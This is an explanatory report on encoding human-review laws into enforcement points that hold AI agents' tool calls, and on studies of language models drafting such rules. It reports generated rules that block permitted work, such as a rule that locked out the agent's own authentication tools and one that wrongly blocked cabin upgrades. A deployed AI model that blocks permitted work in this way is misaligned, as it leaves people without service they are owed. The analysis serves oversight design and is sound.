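The simplest rule is a threshold, such as offering a review if the person stands to lose more than 1,000 dollars. In one of the August draft's examples, a tenant must pay a deposit of 2,500 dollars, while others paid as little as 1,500 for a flat of the same size. The difference is exactly 1,000 dollars, so the tenant would not get a review, but would if the deposit were one dollar higher. A threshold is predictable and easy to apply, but it makes the amount decisive, contrary to the instruction to weigh all the factors.

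SIFMA similarly proposed exempting a category of decisions. Companies could refuse to review high-volume decisions, such as rejected job or credit card applications, if the notice clearly stated the criteria behind the denial. That rule would be easy to encode, but it would let companies refuse review even to an applicant whose file contains someone else's criminal record.

The manager might turn all seven factors into a scored checklist, giving each up to two points in favour of review and granting any request that scores eight or more. The tenant in the August draft loses a home because the tool counted some rental violations, although an investigation had cleared the tenant of them. This case gets two points each for harm, irreversibility and the value of the evidence, and one because the review is fairly simple. It gets none for size, cost or staff, because the company is small and has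 no trained reviewer. The total is seven, so the software refuses a review that the draft presumed to be reasonable.

Ranking the presumption above the score fixes this case, but other faults remain. With fixed points, a shortage of staff always offsets the same amount of harm, and a company that never trains a reviewer lowers every applicant's score by two points. A yes-or-no result also leaves no room for the words "to the extent", because reading two documents that the tenant sent in may still be reasonable when a full audit of the tool costs too much.

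A person can take all this into account, but the assessment takes time. Suppose it takes 20 minutes to decide whether a review is reasonable and 45 minutes to carry one out. Assessing every request first saves time over reviewing them all only if the company refuses more than 44% of them (20 ÷ 45).

These methods work better together. Software can grant a review on its own, because a company breaks no rule by granting a review it did not owe. Only a person should refuse a review, because a refusal needs specific evidence about the case and a score of seven is poor evidence.

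The ground that a review "could not change" the outcome needs particular care, because the recorded facts may be wrong. In another of the draft's examples, a grant programme has an income limit of 75,000 dollars. If someone typed an applicant's income as 76,000 instead of 67,000, only a check of the record will reveal that the outcome should change. An engineer might prevent that check by deciding that nobody above the limit needs a review. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, similarly wanted the Act to exclude tools that apply fixed limits of this kind, because they involve no discretion.

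### When somebody has already broken a duty

Some duties arise only because another was broken. Logicians call them contrary-to-duty obligations, and they caused unexpected trouble for deontic logic, the formal study of obligation. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm set out the problem in *Contrary-to-Duty Imperatives and Deontic Logic* (1963). With O for "it ought to be that" and a dismissal in place of Chisholm's own example, it runs:

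```
1  O(r)          a person ought to review the dismissal first
2  O(r → s)      it ought to be that, if a person reviews it,
                 the letter states so
3  ¬r → O(¬s)    if nobody reviews it, the letter must not
                 state that somebody did
4  ¬r            nobody reviewed it
```

Lines 1 and 2 together imply O(s), which means the letter ought to state that a person reviewed the dismissal. Lines 3 and 4 imply O(¬s), which means the letter ought not to state this. Standard deontic logic treats the two as contradictory, although the four lines make sense together. The conflict arises because O(s) describes what should happen if everyone complies, and someone has already failed to comply.

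Software can contain the same mistake. One of the August draft's sample notices says that "a human reviewer verified the outcome". An engineer who knows that the enforcement point holds every dismissal might hard-code that sentence in the letter template. If a payroll import then dismisses someone during an outage, the employer sends a false letter. The draft required notices to describe accurately the part that any human reviewer played, so the letter would be a second problem on top of the unreviewed dismissal. The template should instead fill in this statement from the review record.

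Later logics avoid the contradiction by tying each obligation to a situation. One approach, due to Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo, writes duties as a chain: do A; if you fail, do B; if you fail at that too, do C. A company can write its response to an unreviewed dismissal in this way, as a workflow that starts from the breach:

```
event     a dismissal took effect with no earlier approval
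hold      all further calls that would carry it out
restore   pay and access, where possible
assign    a reviewer, and store the result as late_review
correct   any letter that mentions a review
notify    counsel and the owner of the rule
```

The result of a later review needs its own name because that review cannot satisfy a duty to review beforehand. If the reviewer's answer set `approved` to true, the log might look as if nothing had gone wrong. The calls that restore pay and access also need an explicit exemption, because a rule that holds every call about the case would otherwise hold them too.

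No statute sets out this chain or its order, and counsel has to check what each law requires after a breach. In Colorado, the company will more often breach its duty by promising a review and never finishing it. A late review within the 60-day cure period may remedy a credit card refusal, but it is hard to see how it could remedy an eviction.

Early violations may have no official consequence. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) reports that the court order in xAI's lawsuit covers violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion. If the order stands, the attorney general may never be able to pursue a company for a review it missed in January. Only the company's own workflow would then correct the error, unless the affected person has a claim under another law, such as an anti-discrimination law.

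### Duties to act in time

SIFMA supported Colorado's limits of 10 days to confirm a request for review and 45 days to answer it, because financial firms already work to similar deadlines.

The drafts contained several other time limits, in a mixture of units. Suppose a rejected applicant contacts the company on Friday, 5 March 2027:

| What the applicant is owed | Limit | Last day |
|---|---|---|
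| Instructions requested by telephone | 24 hours (August draft) | Saturday, 6 March |
| Confirmation of a review request | 10 days (adopted) | Monday, 15 March |
| Answer to an emailed question about the tool | 10 business days (August draft) | Friday, 19 March |
| The same answer | 15 days (October draft) | Saturday, 20 March |
| Result of the review | 45 days (adopted) | Monday, 19 April |

Counsel has to decide whether a deadline that falls on a Saturday moves to Monday. Until counsel decides, the timer should use the Friday before. The October draft gave companies 15 days to list any third parties that hold the relevant data. Crenshaw asked for 45 days, because a company may struggle to trace every upstream supplier in 15. A team should therefore store each limit as a setting, with its source and version, so that it can change the limit without rewriting the workflow.

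An enforcement point cannot ensure that any of these deadlines is met because, as Schneider's result implies, it can stop a call but cannot make anyone act. The company needs a scheduler, a program that runs at set times whether or not the agent does anything. Each morning, the scheduler searches for requests that are close to their deadline. Each request also needs an owner and an alarm that reaches somebody else if the owner does not respond. The owner should be a role with a deputy, rather than a named employee, so that alarms still reach someone after an employee leaves.

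The scheduler can fail silently too. If it crashes, it sends no alarms, which looks the same as having no late requests. A common remedy is to have the scheduler send a short message every day, even when there is nothing to report, and have a separate system raise an alarm when the message does not arrive.

Help-desk software causes another error because many of these systems stop the clock while they wait for a customer to reply. The August draft set a deadline of 45 days from receipt of the request and did not provide for pauses. If the reviewer asks for a document on day 5 and the applicant sends it on day 25, the reviewer has 20 days left, but the help-desk timer might show 40.

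### Pausing the outcome

The August draft also required companies to pause the adverse outcome during a review "where possible", and to do the same while they corrected personal data. SIFMA argued that both pauses went beyond what the Act allows the department to require. The National Law Review mentions only the pause for data correction in its account of the October draft, and neither pause in its account of the adopted rules. A team that builds in a pause for reviews should label it as company policy unless the published text contains it.

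A rule that holds the agent's further calls doesn't fully pause a decision, because the outcome may already be scheduled. Suppose the agent sets an employee's last day as 31 March, and the payroll system will stop the salary that night. If the employee asks for a review on 20 March, there is no further agent call to hold. The workflow has to call the payroll system itself, move the date, and check that the change took effect. When the review ends, the workflow has to restore the original plan or cancel it. Otherwise, the pause lasts until somebody notices.

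"Where possible" is another open standard, but a table listing what is possible for each type of outcome can cover much of it. A landlord can usually let a tenant stay for another 45 days. A bank can postpone sending a debt to collectors. An employer can keep a rejected application open, but the review may come too late to matter once someone else has accepted the job. The agent could therefore check for open reviews before it closes a posting, though this would slow hiring.

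### When the laws of several places apply

A company that operates in several places can apply the strictest law everywhere if it can meet all the duties together. For example, an employer can have a person approve each dismissal and also offer a review afterwards, and no law forbids either. But Barnes & Thornburg advise national employers not to rely only on a single nationwide policy. Such a policy can fail for several reasons.

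Some duties have no strictest version that would satisfy every jurisdiction. Jones Walker notes that Colorado companies must keep records for at least three years after each consequential decision. The GDPR forbids companies from keeping personal data for longer than they need it, and German employers commonly delete rejected applicants' files after about six months. A company that used one retention period in both places would probably break one of the two laws.

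A notice copied from one state can also be false in another. Zweifel-Keegan explains that California's notice must be given at or before the time the business collects the data, and must describe the right to opt out. Colorado accepts a prominent public notice and gives no right to opt out. If a retailer uses the California text for applicants in Denver, it offers them an opt-out it may be unable to honour. It could honour the offer voluntarily, but Taft, Stettinius & Hollister point out that an opt-out probably requires a workable alternative process without the technology. The retailer would then have to run that process in both states.

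Two laws may also conflict over the same document. SIFMA gives the example of a lender that refuses credit. Federal rules supply a model form for the refusal, and altering it carries legal risk, but Colorado's rules require extra content. SIFMA proposed leaving the federal form unchanged and sending a Colorado supplement with it. According to the National Law Review, a federal notice suffices under the adopted rules only if it also satisfies Colorado's requirements, so counsel should check whether a supplement is enough.

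Pausing every adverse outcome can break the law. A bank that did this would keep open an account that sanctions law requires it to freeze. Colorado's Act avoids this by excluding sanctions compliance and fraud prevention, as Mondaq notes, but someone who copies the pause into a global policy may leave out the exclusions.

Laws within one state can also conflict. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2026) asked Colorado to ease tensions between its law on automated decisions and its privacy act, including differences in definitions, transparency duties and consumer rights.

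It is safer to label each rule with the law it comes from and the facts that make that law apply. A Californian who applies for a job in Denver may come under both states' rules, so the enforcement point should evaluate both sets. If the rules can all be followed together, it applies them all. If they conflict, it needs a ranking from counsel, because neither state's law outranks the other, though federal law can override either. A case without a ranking has to go to a person.

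### What to do with an uncertain case

Some calls will remain uncertain even when a team does this work carefully, because a fact is missing, a standard is vague or two rules conflict. The system can block such a call, refer it to a person, or allow it and log it.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 uncertain calls a month. A person should have reviewed 30 of them first, and the other 970 are harmless.

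| Default | Result | Who bears the error |
|---|---|---|
| Block | 970 harmless actions stop, along with the 30 | Staff, and anyone waiting for the action |
| Refer | All 1,000 wait for a person; at 10 minutes each, that takes 167 hours | Reviewers, and people with serious cases who get less of their time |
| Allow and log | All 1,000 go through | The 30 people whose cases nobody reviewed |

A log helps those 30 people only if somebody reads it and can reverse the decision. An auditor who reads 100 entries at random will find about three of the 30 cases.

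The right default depends partly on the action. Blocking a dismissal keeps the employee in work while someone finds the missing fact, so the delay mostly burdens the employer. Blocking a loan approval leaves the applicant without the money. If a health insurer's agent is unsure whether it may refuse a treatment and the system only blocks the refusal, the patient gets no answer, which may amount to the delay that California's SB 1120 forbids. The system therefore has to send that case to a clinician quickly.

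Whether to allow an agent's call and log it also depends on when the law requires a person to act. If a person must act before the decision, as is usually the case for dismissals in Germany, allowing the call and logging it means accepting a breach. Colorado requires no review before a rejection, so an employer can allow the call and use the log to send the notice and prepare for a request for human review.

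A referral to a human reviewer needs a default outcome in case nobody answers. If the software approves a call after 48 hours of silence, referrals that reviewers don't reach in a busy week are all approved, possibly without a log entry to show that no person was involved. If it refuses after 48 hours, people waiting for a loan or a treatment are denied because nobody answered. For those cases, the timeout should send the call to another reviewer.

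The company that chooses the default pays for delays and reviewers' hours, but an employee dismissed without review bears most of the harm from a wrong "allow". A product team that measures only its own costs will therefore tend to allow too much. The owner of the legal duty should set the default for each tool and record who would be harmed by a wrong default.

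## How reliably can language models draft the rules?

According to *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025), an experienced annotator takes five to eight minutes to write a rule by hand, or roughly four to seven hours for the paper's 51 rules from Articles 8 to 15 of the EU's AI Act. The paper's language-model pipeline, Policy-to-Tests, extracted those rules in about an hour for $3.50. At that price, a company could redraft its rules every time a law changed. But the drafts also have to be correct, and studies of rule drafting use "correct" to mean three different things.

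### Three meanings of "correct"

Under California's SB 947, an employer that "primarily relies" on a system's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision. Suppose a model drafts an approval rule from that requirement for the retailer's personnel agent.

The draft might look for the reviewer's report in an argument called `report_id`, which `terminate_employment` doesn't have. That rule does not run, so the enforcement point blocks either every dismissal or none, depending on how it treats missing facts. A better draft might run but cover only dismissals, although the sentence also covers discipline. Another draft might cover both and define "primarily relies" as a weight above 50% in the agent's formula. That fits the words, but a lawyer who knows the employer will carry the burden of proof would probably read them differently.

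Software can test whether a rule runs, but a person has to check whether it matches the sentence it translates. A careful layperson can often do that. Whether the model interpreted the sentence correctly is a legal question, and the answer may depend on a definition, another clause or a court judgment that the model never received.

### How a compiler turns a policy into rules

The most detailed measurements come from Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*. NOMOS is a compiler that turns a written policy into rules for an enforcement point:

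1. Software splits the policy into clauses and records where each one came from.
2. A language model reads each clause and proposes candidate rules. For each candidate it picks a condition from a fixed list and names the tools that the rule should guard. It does this five times, because its answers vary.
3. Software checks each candidate against the list of tools and their arguments, and repairs or rejects the faulty ones. It then keeps the candidates that most of the five runs produced.
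4. Software writes out the surviving rules, each with the sentence it came from.
5. While the agent works, the enforcement point allows or blocks each call. It takes its facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, never from the agent's statements.

Only the second step uses a language model. A person prepares the list of conditions, 34 across three test domains, and tables of which tools can satisfy each condition and which arguments it reads, so part of the interpretation happens before the model starts. For example, a model drafting the dismissal rule could choose `outside_document` only if somebody had already decided that outside documents matter and written the code to look for them.

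### Rules that cannot work

Yu and colleagues compiled the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, a later version of the customer-service test τ-bench. They used a model with 26 billion parameters, small enough for a company to run on its own machines. The model proposed 79 candidate rules for the airline and 53 for the retailer. NOMOS reduced these to 10 and 5, mostly by merging duplicates, since five runs tend to propose the same rule five times. But 36.7% of the airline candidates and 13.2% of the retail ones had structural defects, meaning they named real tools but could not work properly as written.

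| Candidates | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed by the model | 79 | 53 |
| Blocked the very tool that would satisfy the rule | 0 | 4 |
| Demanded confirmation for harmless lookups | 5 | 0 |
| Read an argument that the tool does not have | 8 | 1 |
| Set a condition that no tool in the system can satisfy | 5 | 0 |
| Applied to "all tools" with no way to narrow them down | 11 | 2 |
| *All structural defects* | *29* | *7* |
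| Appeared in too few of the five runs | 3 | 1 |
| Merged as duplicates | 42 | 45 |
| Rules enforced | 10 | 5 |

(The rows overlap a little, because NOMOS repairs some defective candidates and keeps them.)

The four self-blocking candidates came from a sentence that tells the agent to authenticate the customer at the beginning of the conversation. The model drafted a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had done so, including the two that find a customer by email address or by name and zip code. The agent can't authenticate anyone without those tools, so it could never have helped a customer under this rule. NOMOS repaired the rule by exempting the two lookup tools. An approval rule could fail in the same way if it blocked every personnel tool until a reviewer approved, including the tool that sends the file to the reviewer.

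In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks, and 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules that the compiler produced could not work. A frontier model made some of the same mistakes. Six of its 91 candidate airline rules referred to an argument that the tool lacks, and one of its rules required authentication in an airline system that has no tool for it, so that rule would have refused every call.

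The checks are quick comparisons of names and mostly examine one rule at a time, so two rules can each pass and still block each other. For example, one rule might forbid the agent from assigning a reviewer until the file is complete, while another forbids it from adding to the file until a reviewer is assigned.

### A rule that gets the policy backwards

Some bad rules pass every structural check. A telephone company's policy in the same benchmark requires the agent to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". During development, NOMOS compiled this into a ban on sending a request while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one.

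Yu and colleagues can detect such errors by replaying a rule over recorded runs of an agent that worked without rules. In the successful runs, this rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition also guarded the tool that resumes a customer's line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls. The error was therefore in applying the condition to payment requests, and deleting the whole rule would also have removed a useful check on resuming lines.

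Replay takes little work because the recordings already exist, but it would be a misleading test for a new human-review rule. NOMOS flags a rule that would have refused at least 90% of a tool's calls in successful runs. If an employer has dismissed people without review until now, a correct approval rule would refuse all of those past dismissals, and the replay would flag it as defective. In the airline test, the rule that requires the customer's confirmation came close to that threshold, as it would have refused 5 of 6 bookings in successful runs. Replay also finds only rules that refuse too much, so a rule that misses dismissals made through the scheduling tool would pass.

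### What the compiled rules achieved

To measure the effect of NOMOS, Yu and colleagues wrote separate reference rules by hand, 16 for the airline and 11 for the retailer, and used them to score every call to a tool that can change a record. With NOMOS, the share of these calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% (234 of 353) to 2.6% (3 of 116) for the airline agent, and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail.

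The airline agent made far fewer changes under NOMOS, which refused 226 attempts. The agent still completed more tasks, 47.6% against 39.2%, but the gain was statistically clear only when Yu and colleagues counted tasks completed two, three or four times in a row. In retail, task completion hardly changed.

These improvements are large, but their size depends on how one reads the policy, which requires the agent to obtain "explicit user confirmation (yes)" before it changes anything. If a customer agrees to three changes with one "yes", the reference rules count two violations. If one "yes" covers everything the agent has just announced, the violation rate without NOMOS falls from 66.3% to 36.8% for the airline and from 30.8% to 13.6% for retail. NOMOS reduces violations under both readings. Counsel would have to decide, in the same way, whether an HR officer who approves a list of forty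 dismissals with one click has approved each of them.

Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 involved two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule. One limits where a refund may go, and the other forbids exchanging an item for itself. The hand-written reference rules covered both clauses only in part, which Yu and colleagues discovered when they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit a sample of calls. After they repaired the reference rules, the measured retail violation rate under NOMOS rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, although the agent had not changed. If both sets of rules had no rule for a clause, violations of it would have been neither blocked nor counted. The compiler proposed rules for only 6 of the 8 sections in the airline policy and 8 of the 12 in the retail policy.

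Omissions are common in other systems too. *GUIDE* (2026) describes a pipeline that extracted 3,896 rules from 115 company documents and sent 28.6% of the rules to people, mostly because a rule captured the main case but missed the edge conditions. Models can also add too much. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), a model's drafts tended to include unnecessary checks, though the drafts scored the same as hand-written versions on a retail test.

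### A rule that reaches past its clause

NOMOS turned the airline policy's clause "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that blocks `update_reservation_flights` for any basic-economy booking. But the agent uses the same tool to change the cabin, so the rule also blocks upgrades from basic economy, which another clause allows if customers keep their flights.

Yu and colleagues examined 15 refusals under this rule in successful runs. All 15 calls had tried to change only the cabin, and the researchers identify four as wrongly refused. In the other 11, the model that judged the refusals found faults that no rule covered, such as how the agent had presented the price.

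The rule runs, and it matches its source sentence well enough when that sentence is read alone, but a lawyer would have read it together with the cabin clause. The hand-written reference rules contain the same mistake, so comparing the two sets could not reveal it. In a replay, the reference rules refused all 228 airline calls that the compiled rules refused.

### Drafting from statutes

An airline policy written for an agent mostly mentions things that the booking system stores, such as bags, passengers and payment cards, but the things a statute mentions rarely match what a company's database stores as closely.

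Policy-to-Tests drew rules from the US health-privacy regulation under HIPAA, a NIST framework, a Microsoft standard and articles of the AI Act, including Article 14 on human oversight. Two people separately converted sampled passages into rules, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. Datla and colleagues then compared the pipeline's rules with this human set. Of the passages where people had found rules, the pipeline also found rules in 55% of those from the AI Act and 76% of those from HIPAA.

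The content of the rules matched less well. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity across entries such as actor, condition and requirement was 0.24 for the AI Act and no higher than 0.30 for any document. A language model assigned many of these scores. Datla and colleagues describe the rules as closely matching strong human baselines. That is a fair description of how well passages were located, but it is hard to reconcile with the similarity scores.

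The pipeline tended to drop qualifiers, miss conditions in cross-referenced passages, and blur the differences between "may", "should" and "shall". Such details can decide a case under a human-review law. For example, a draft that omits "to the extent commercially reasonable" from Colorado's duty gives every applicant a right that the statute limits. The pipeline also classed only a third of its AI Act rules as testable, compared with 86% of its HIPAA rules.

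*De Jure* (Guliani, Gill and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results without human annotators. One model extracts the rules, another scores them on 19 criteria, and the first rewrites low-scoring parts up to three times. The final scores averaged 4.71 out of 5 for the AI Act, 4.76 for HIPAA and over 4.8 for the US Investment Advisers Act. For the Advisers Act, all four extracting models scored lowest on the details of individual rules, such as conditions and exceptions.

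The two AI Act results, 0.24 out of 1 and 4.71 out of 5, measure different things. Datla and colleagues compared drafts with rules that people had written. In De Jure, the judge that awards the final score also directs the repairs, and the system keeps whichever version scored highest. If the judge misinterprets a clause, the repairs will make the rule fit that misinterpretation. Guliani and colleagues argue that their judge is not simply lenient, because it scored the less orderly laws lower and failed a poor extraction until the model had repaired it. That is reasonable evidence that the judge can detect missing details, but it doesn't establish that the judge interprets the law correctly.

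Guliani and colleagues also compared the two systems directly. One model wrote 100 questions about HIPAA, another answered them using each system's rules, and a judge model compared the answers. The judge rated the answers based on De Jure's rules better in 73.8% of comparisons when the answering model received one rule per question, and in 84.0% when it received ten. De Jure's rules probably preserve more conditions and exceptions, but no lawyer checked the answers.

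### Errors that took a lawyer to find

In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote a rule, a list of facts and a scenario about a GDPR article, and four other models scored the result. The 400 samples that averaged above 70 out of 100 went on to human review. Six annotators selected the 120 clearest and sorted them into good and bad cases, and a legal expert reviewed their work.

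The study by Nguyen and colleagues is useful for its bad cases, all of which had passed the four automatic judges. It gives no error rate because it does not report how many cases were good. A rate would also have been hard to interpret, because the annotators deliberately chose clear cases and no two of them assessed the same one.

In one example, a manufacturer hires an occupational health provider to examine its machine operators. The provider may lawfully process their medical data. The manufacturer's HR department then asks for details, including anxiety scores and medication, to help plan staffing. The drafted rule treated the whole programme as a single activity, so the provider's permission also covered HR. The law requires each organisation to have its own basis for using the data. This flaw could let an employer's AI agent use health data in a dismissal decision.

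In another case, a customer asks for a copy of her data to take to a competing service. The model wrote the rule so that she has this right only once her identity check is complete. A company may check her identity before it sends the data, but she has the right even before the check. If a model drafted Colorado's duty this way, an applicant whose identity check was still pending would have no right to a review, and the 45-day timer would never start.

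Models could extract the wrong facts even when the rule was sound. One scenario asked whether a proposed change to a consent screen was lawful, but the model extracted facts about the old screen. Sometimes a model extracted no facts so that the rule would return the expected answer, "false".

Models did best on articles that list explicit conditions, such as the GDPR article on the right to take one's data elsewhere. They had more trouble with absolute rights, narrow exceptions, duties a person can break by doing nothing, and rules that depend on who is acting.

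### Proof and its limits

A mathematical proof might seem to avoid the need for a judge. In Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues' *VeriGuard* (2025), a model writes the policy as Python code and also writes the constraints that the code must satisfy. A verifier then tries to prove a statement of the form

```
{ precondition }  policy code  { postcondition }
```

which means that if the precondition holds before the code runs, the postcondition holds afterwards. For a dismissal, the postcondition might be that the code allows the call only if a reviewer has approved it. But if the model takes "reviewer" to mean anyone in HR, it will probably write that meaning into both the code and the constraint, and the proof will succeed. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on a user checking that the constraints express what the user meant.

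VeriGuard made the right decision in every case in a test of who may read which hospital records, and in 95% to 97% of cases in a test of which users may do what on the web. Both benchmarks come with a correct answer for each request. The scores also depend on a separate model that reads the agent's data and fills in the facts the policy needs, a step the proof does not cover. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026), which checks GDPR conditions in four agent workflows, measured the effect of errors in such facts. Its monitor raised no false alarms with exact facts, but false alarms rose to as much as 16% when the researchers introduced errors into 10% of each category of facts.

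*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) separates the checks more openly. Software tests the drafted Cedar policies for syntax errors, schema mismatches and contradictions, while a language model assesses whether they mean the same as the instructions. The software is reliable for what it tests, so most of the uncertainty is in the model's assessment.

### Compiled rules in a car

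*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) compiles the written policy of a simulated in-car assistant into executable rules. One rule requires the agent, when it switches on the air conditioning, to close any window that is more than 20% open. The compiled version looks up each window's position, compares it with 20% and lists the windows the agent still has to close. Listing missing actions in this way could also suit a legal duty such as sending a notice with a dismissal.

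The benchmark's organisers scored the system on 30 hidden tasks with three attempts each. It succeeded on all three attempts in 53.3% of tasks, against 50.0% for the organisers' own agent, a difference of one task. On a single attempt it scored 66.7% against 60.0%. The system also contains 25 other checks, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the compiled rules.

It did worst on tasks with ambiguous requests. Code could check that the agent had asked the driver a question and received a "yes", but not whether the agent should have asked. Approval rules have the same weakness when a dismissal takes another form, such as a change to the shift schedule.

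The table compares the six systems. Several of them also resist hostile instructions well, but that is little evidence that their rules state the law correctly.

| System | Source text | Who or what judged correctness | Result | Sense of "correct" tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOMOS, Yu and colleagues | Airline and retail policies written for a benchmark | Hand-written reference rules, with a model's audit | Violations down from 66.3% to 2.6% and from 30.8% to 6.9% | Runs; partly, matches the sentence |
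| Policy-to-Tests, Datla and colleagues | AI Act, HIPAA, NIST framework, Microsoft standard | Rules written by people; a model scored much of the similarity | For the AI Act, 55% of passages found and similarity of 0.24 | Matches the sentence |
| De Jure, Guliani and colleagues | Investment Advisers Act, HIPAA, AI Act | A language model | Above 4.70 out of 5 for all three laws | Matches the sentence, as a model judges it |
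| GDPR study, Nguyen and colleagues | GDPR | Four models, then six annotators and a legal expert | 400 samples passed the models; no error rate | Reads the law as a lawyer would, in selected cases |
| In-car system, Bouchekir and colleagues | Assistant policy written for a benchmark | The benchmark's scoring | 16 of 30 tasks on all three attempts, against 15 | Runs |
| VeriGuard, Miculicich and colleagues | Access rules from benchmarks | A proof against model-written constraints; the benchmarks' answers | 100% and 95% to 97% accuracy | Runs; matches the benchmarks' rules |

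### What this leaves open for human-review laws

Three of the six studies started from statutes but did not enforce the resulting rules on an agent's tool calls. The other three controlled an agent's actions, but used policies or access rules from benchmarks. None of the six turned a sentence of law into a rule, used that rule to hold an agent's tool calls, and then asked a lawyer whether the system had held the right calls.

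The closest thing to an approval rule in these tests is NOMOS's requirement that the customer confirm, which accounted for 61% of refusals in the airline test and 84% in retail. This requirement is much simpler than human review because customers confirm their own requests, so the software doesn't need to know about their training, authority and independence, as it does for a reviewer.

Human-review laws contain the same structures that caused trouble in the GDPR study. Examples are Colorado's duty to answer requests, the separate duties of credit agencies and lenders after SCHUFA, and the UK's stricter treatment of health data. The examples Nguyen and colleagues discuss concern consent, marketing, health data and the right to take data elsewhere, and none concerns Article 22.

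The target language can also fail to capture a duty. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) reports that its system's remaining mistakes are "errors of reading, not of format", but also that the system enforces duties stated with "must" only as permissions. A law requiring a clinician to review a denial would then become a rule that allows the review but does not require it.

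Language models can draft tax rules more accurately when their output is checked against known answers. In *Law And Order* (2026), the most advanced model reached 66% accuracy on its own when it turned tax forms and instructions into programs. After the researchers checked each cell against tax returns that people had completed and had the system repair its errors, the programs got every cell right on 51 new returns. Human-review laws have no comparable set of answers. SB 947 and Colorado's Act do not apply until 2027, so no court has yet decided when an employer "primarily relies" on a score or when a reviewer "defaults" to one.

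The experiments with statutes relied largely on models such as GPT-5-mini. The best models of late 2026 are far stronger and would probably avoid many of the simpler errors, such as dropping qualifiers and missing cross-references. But where a phrase has no settled meaning, a stronger model can only offer another interpretation, and counsel must still decide whether the company should rely on it.

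## How are translated rules checked, approved and kept current?

A rule can misstate the law even after it has passed through lawyers, engineers and a compiler. Governments have encoded benefits law in software for decades, and two of their failures show how wrong rules get into use and why they stay in use.

### Colorado's 900 wrong rules

Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's new software for deciding who receives public benefits, according to Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008). One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that weren't in any law. Another denied it to pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility". The software also wrongly gave food stamps to college students who didn't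 work the 20 hours a week that federal law required.

Citron attributes the software's wrong decisions to programmers changing the policy while translating it, usually without meaning to. Caseworkers reviewed and finalised the decisions, but hundreds of thousands of wrong ones still went out. A state audit found at least one error in 72% of a sample of food stamp applications and in 41% of a sample of Medicaid cases.

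Corrections were slow. A newspaper reported the problem for cancer patients in May 2005, but the fix came only in March 2007. While waiting for corrections, caseworkers entered fictitious data to get around the errors, and officials published 5,943 pages of such workarounds. The software also kept no record of the facts and law behind each step of a decision.

Colorado was still using the system in December 2025. Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025) puts the state's spending on Deloitte, which has maintained the software since 2018, at $315 million or more by the end of fiscal year 2025. The state's new Act on automated decisions will not cover the system. According to Mondaq, the Department of Law wrote in October that the Act does not apply to state and local governments, though it encouraged them to comply voluntarily.

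### Robodebt and the unlawful specification

Australia's Robodebt scheme failed in a different way. Welfare payments there depend on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. The software divided the annual figure evenly across the year's fortnights and treated any difference from what the person had reported as a debt. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 from July to December, lost the job, and correctly reported no income while on benefits from January to June. Averaging gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software would wrongly find A$13,000 of undeclared income over the 13 fortnights on benefits.

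The method had no basis in law. In 2019 the government conceded in court that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. By then the agency had raised hundreds of thousands of wrongful debts, and the later class action settlement was worth more than A$1.8 billion.

Colorado's programmers departed from the policy, but Robodebt's code implemented the averaging that the policy called for, so a test comparing the code with its specification would have passed, and better programming would not have helped. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) draws on earlier research to explain that Robodebt's developers could have followed standards that lawyers and officials had presented, but prioritized an efficient design that saved the government money.

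### When several people encode the same law

People once saw encoding as a largely literal exercise, with each piece of the law matched to a piece of code. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) report in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* that researchers now question this. One reason is that people who encode the same text separately produce different rules.

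In late 2020, three legally trained research assistants in Australia independently encoded the same four sections of the country's Copyright Act. On average, any two of them shared 4.27% of their basic terms and none of their rules. The next week, they spent two hours agreeing on a vocabulary before encoding three other sections. They then shared 57.64% of their terms but only 1.01% of their rules. After researchers tidied up spelling, tenses and faulty rule structures, the share of rules in common rose to 16.85% for the first week and 38.72% for the second.

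These percentages overstate the disagreement, because two rules with the same effect count as different if they are structured differently. The comparison also involved only three people, and the sections changed between weeks. But some differences affected the meaning. The Act lists matters to which a decision-maker "shall" have regard, and one of the three people encoded them as plain facts, which removed the duty to consider them. The same mistake in encoding Colorado's definition of meaningful human review would replace the duty to consider primary evidence with a statement that the evidence exists.

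Escher and colleagues gave 15 teams a short passage of US bankruptcy law and asked each to write a program that tells people which debts they will still owe after bankruptcy. Nine teams had one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. The passage lists several kinds of debt, including debts from fraud, child support and student loans, and a program has to check each kind independently. Only two programs did. Some stopped as soon as a user reported child support, so the user never learned about relief from student loans. Several teams of computer scientists believed that a fraudster could escape a debt by enrolling in school.

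One of the correct programs came from a mixed team and one from a team without a lawyer. The study is too small to show that lawyers make no difference, and because the participants were students with less than five hours, it resembles a weekend hackathon more than a large company's project. The study is more useful for showing how the mixed teams failed. The law students generally understood the passage, but the outlines they wrote for their partners often didn't specify where the program should stop or what to do about someone with two kinds of debt. The programmers then treated the outline as the authority, even when the law student objected aloud.

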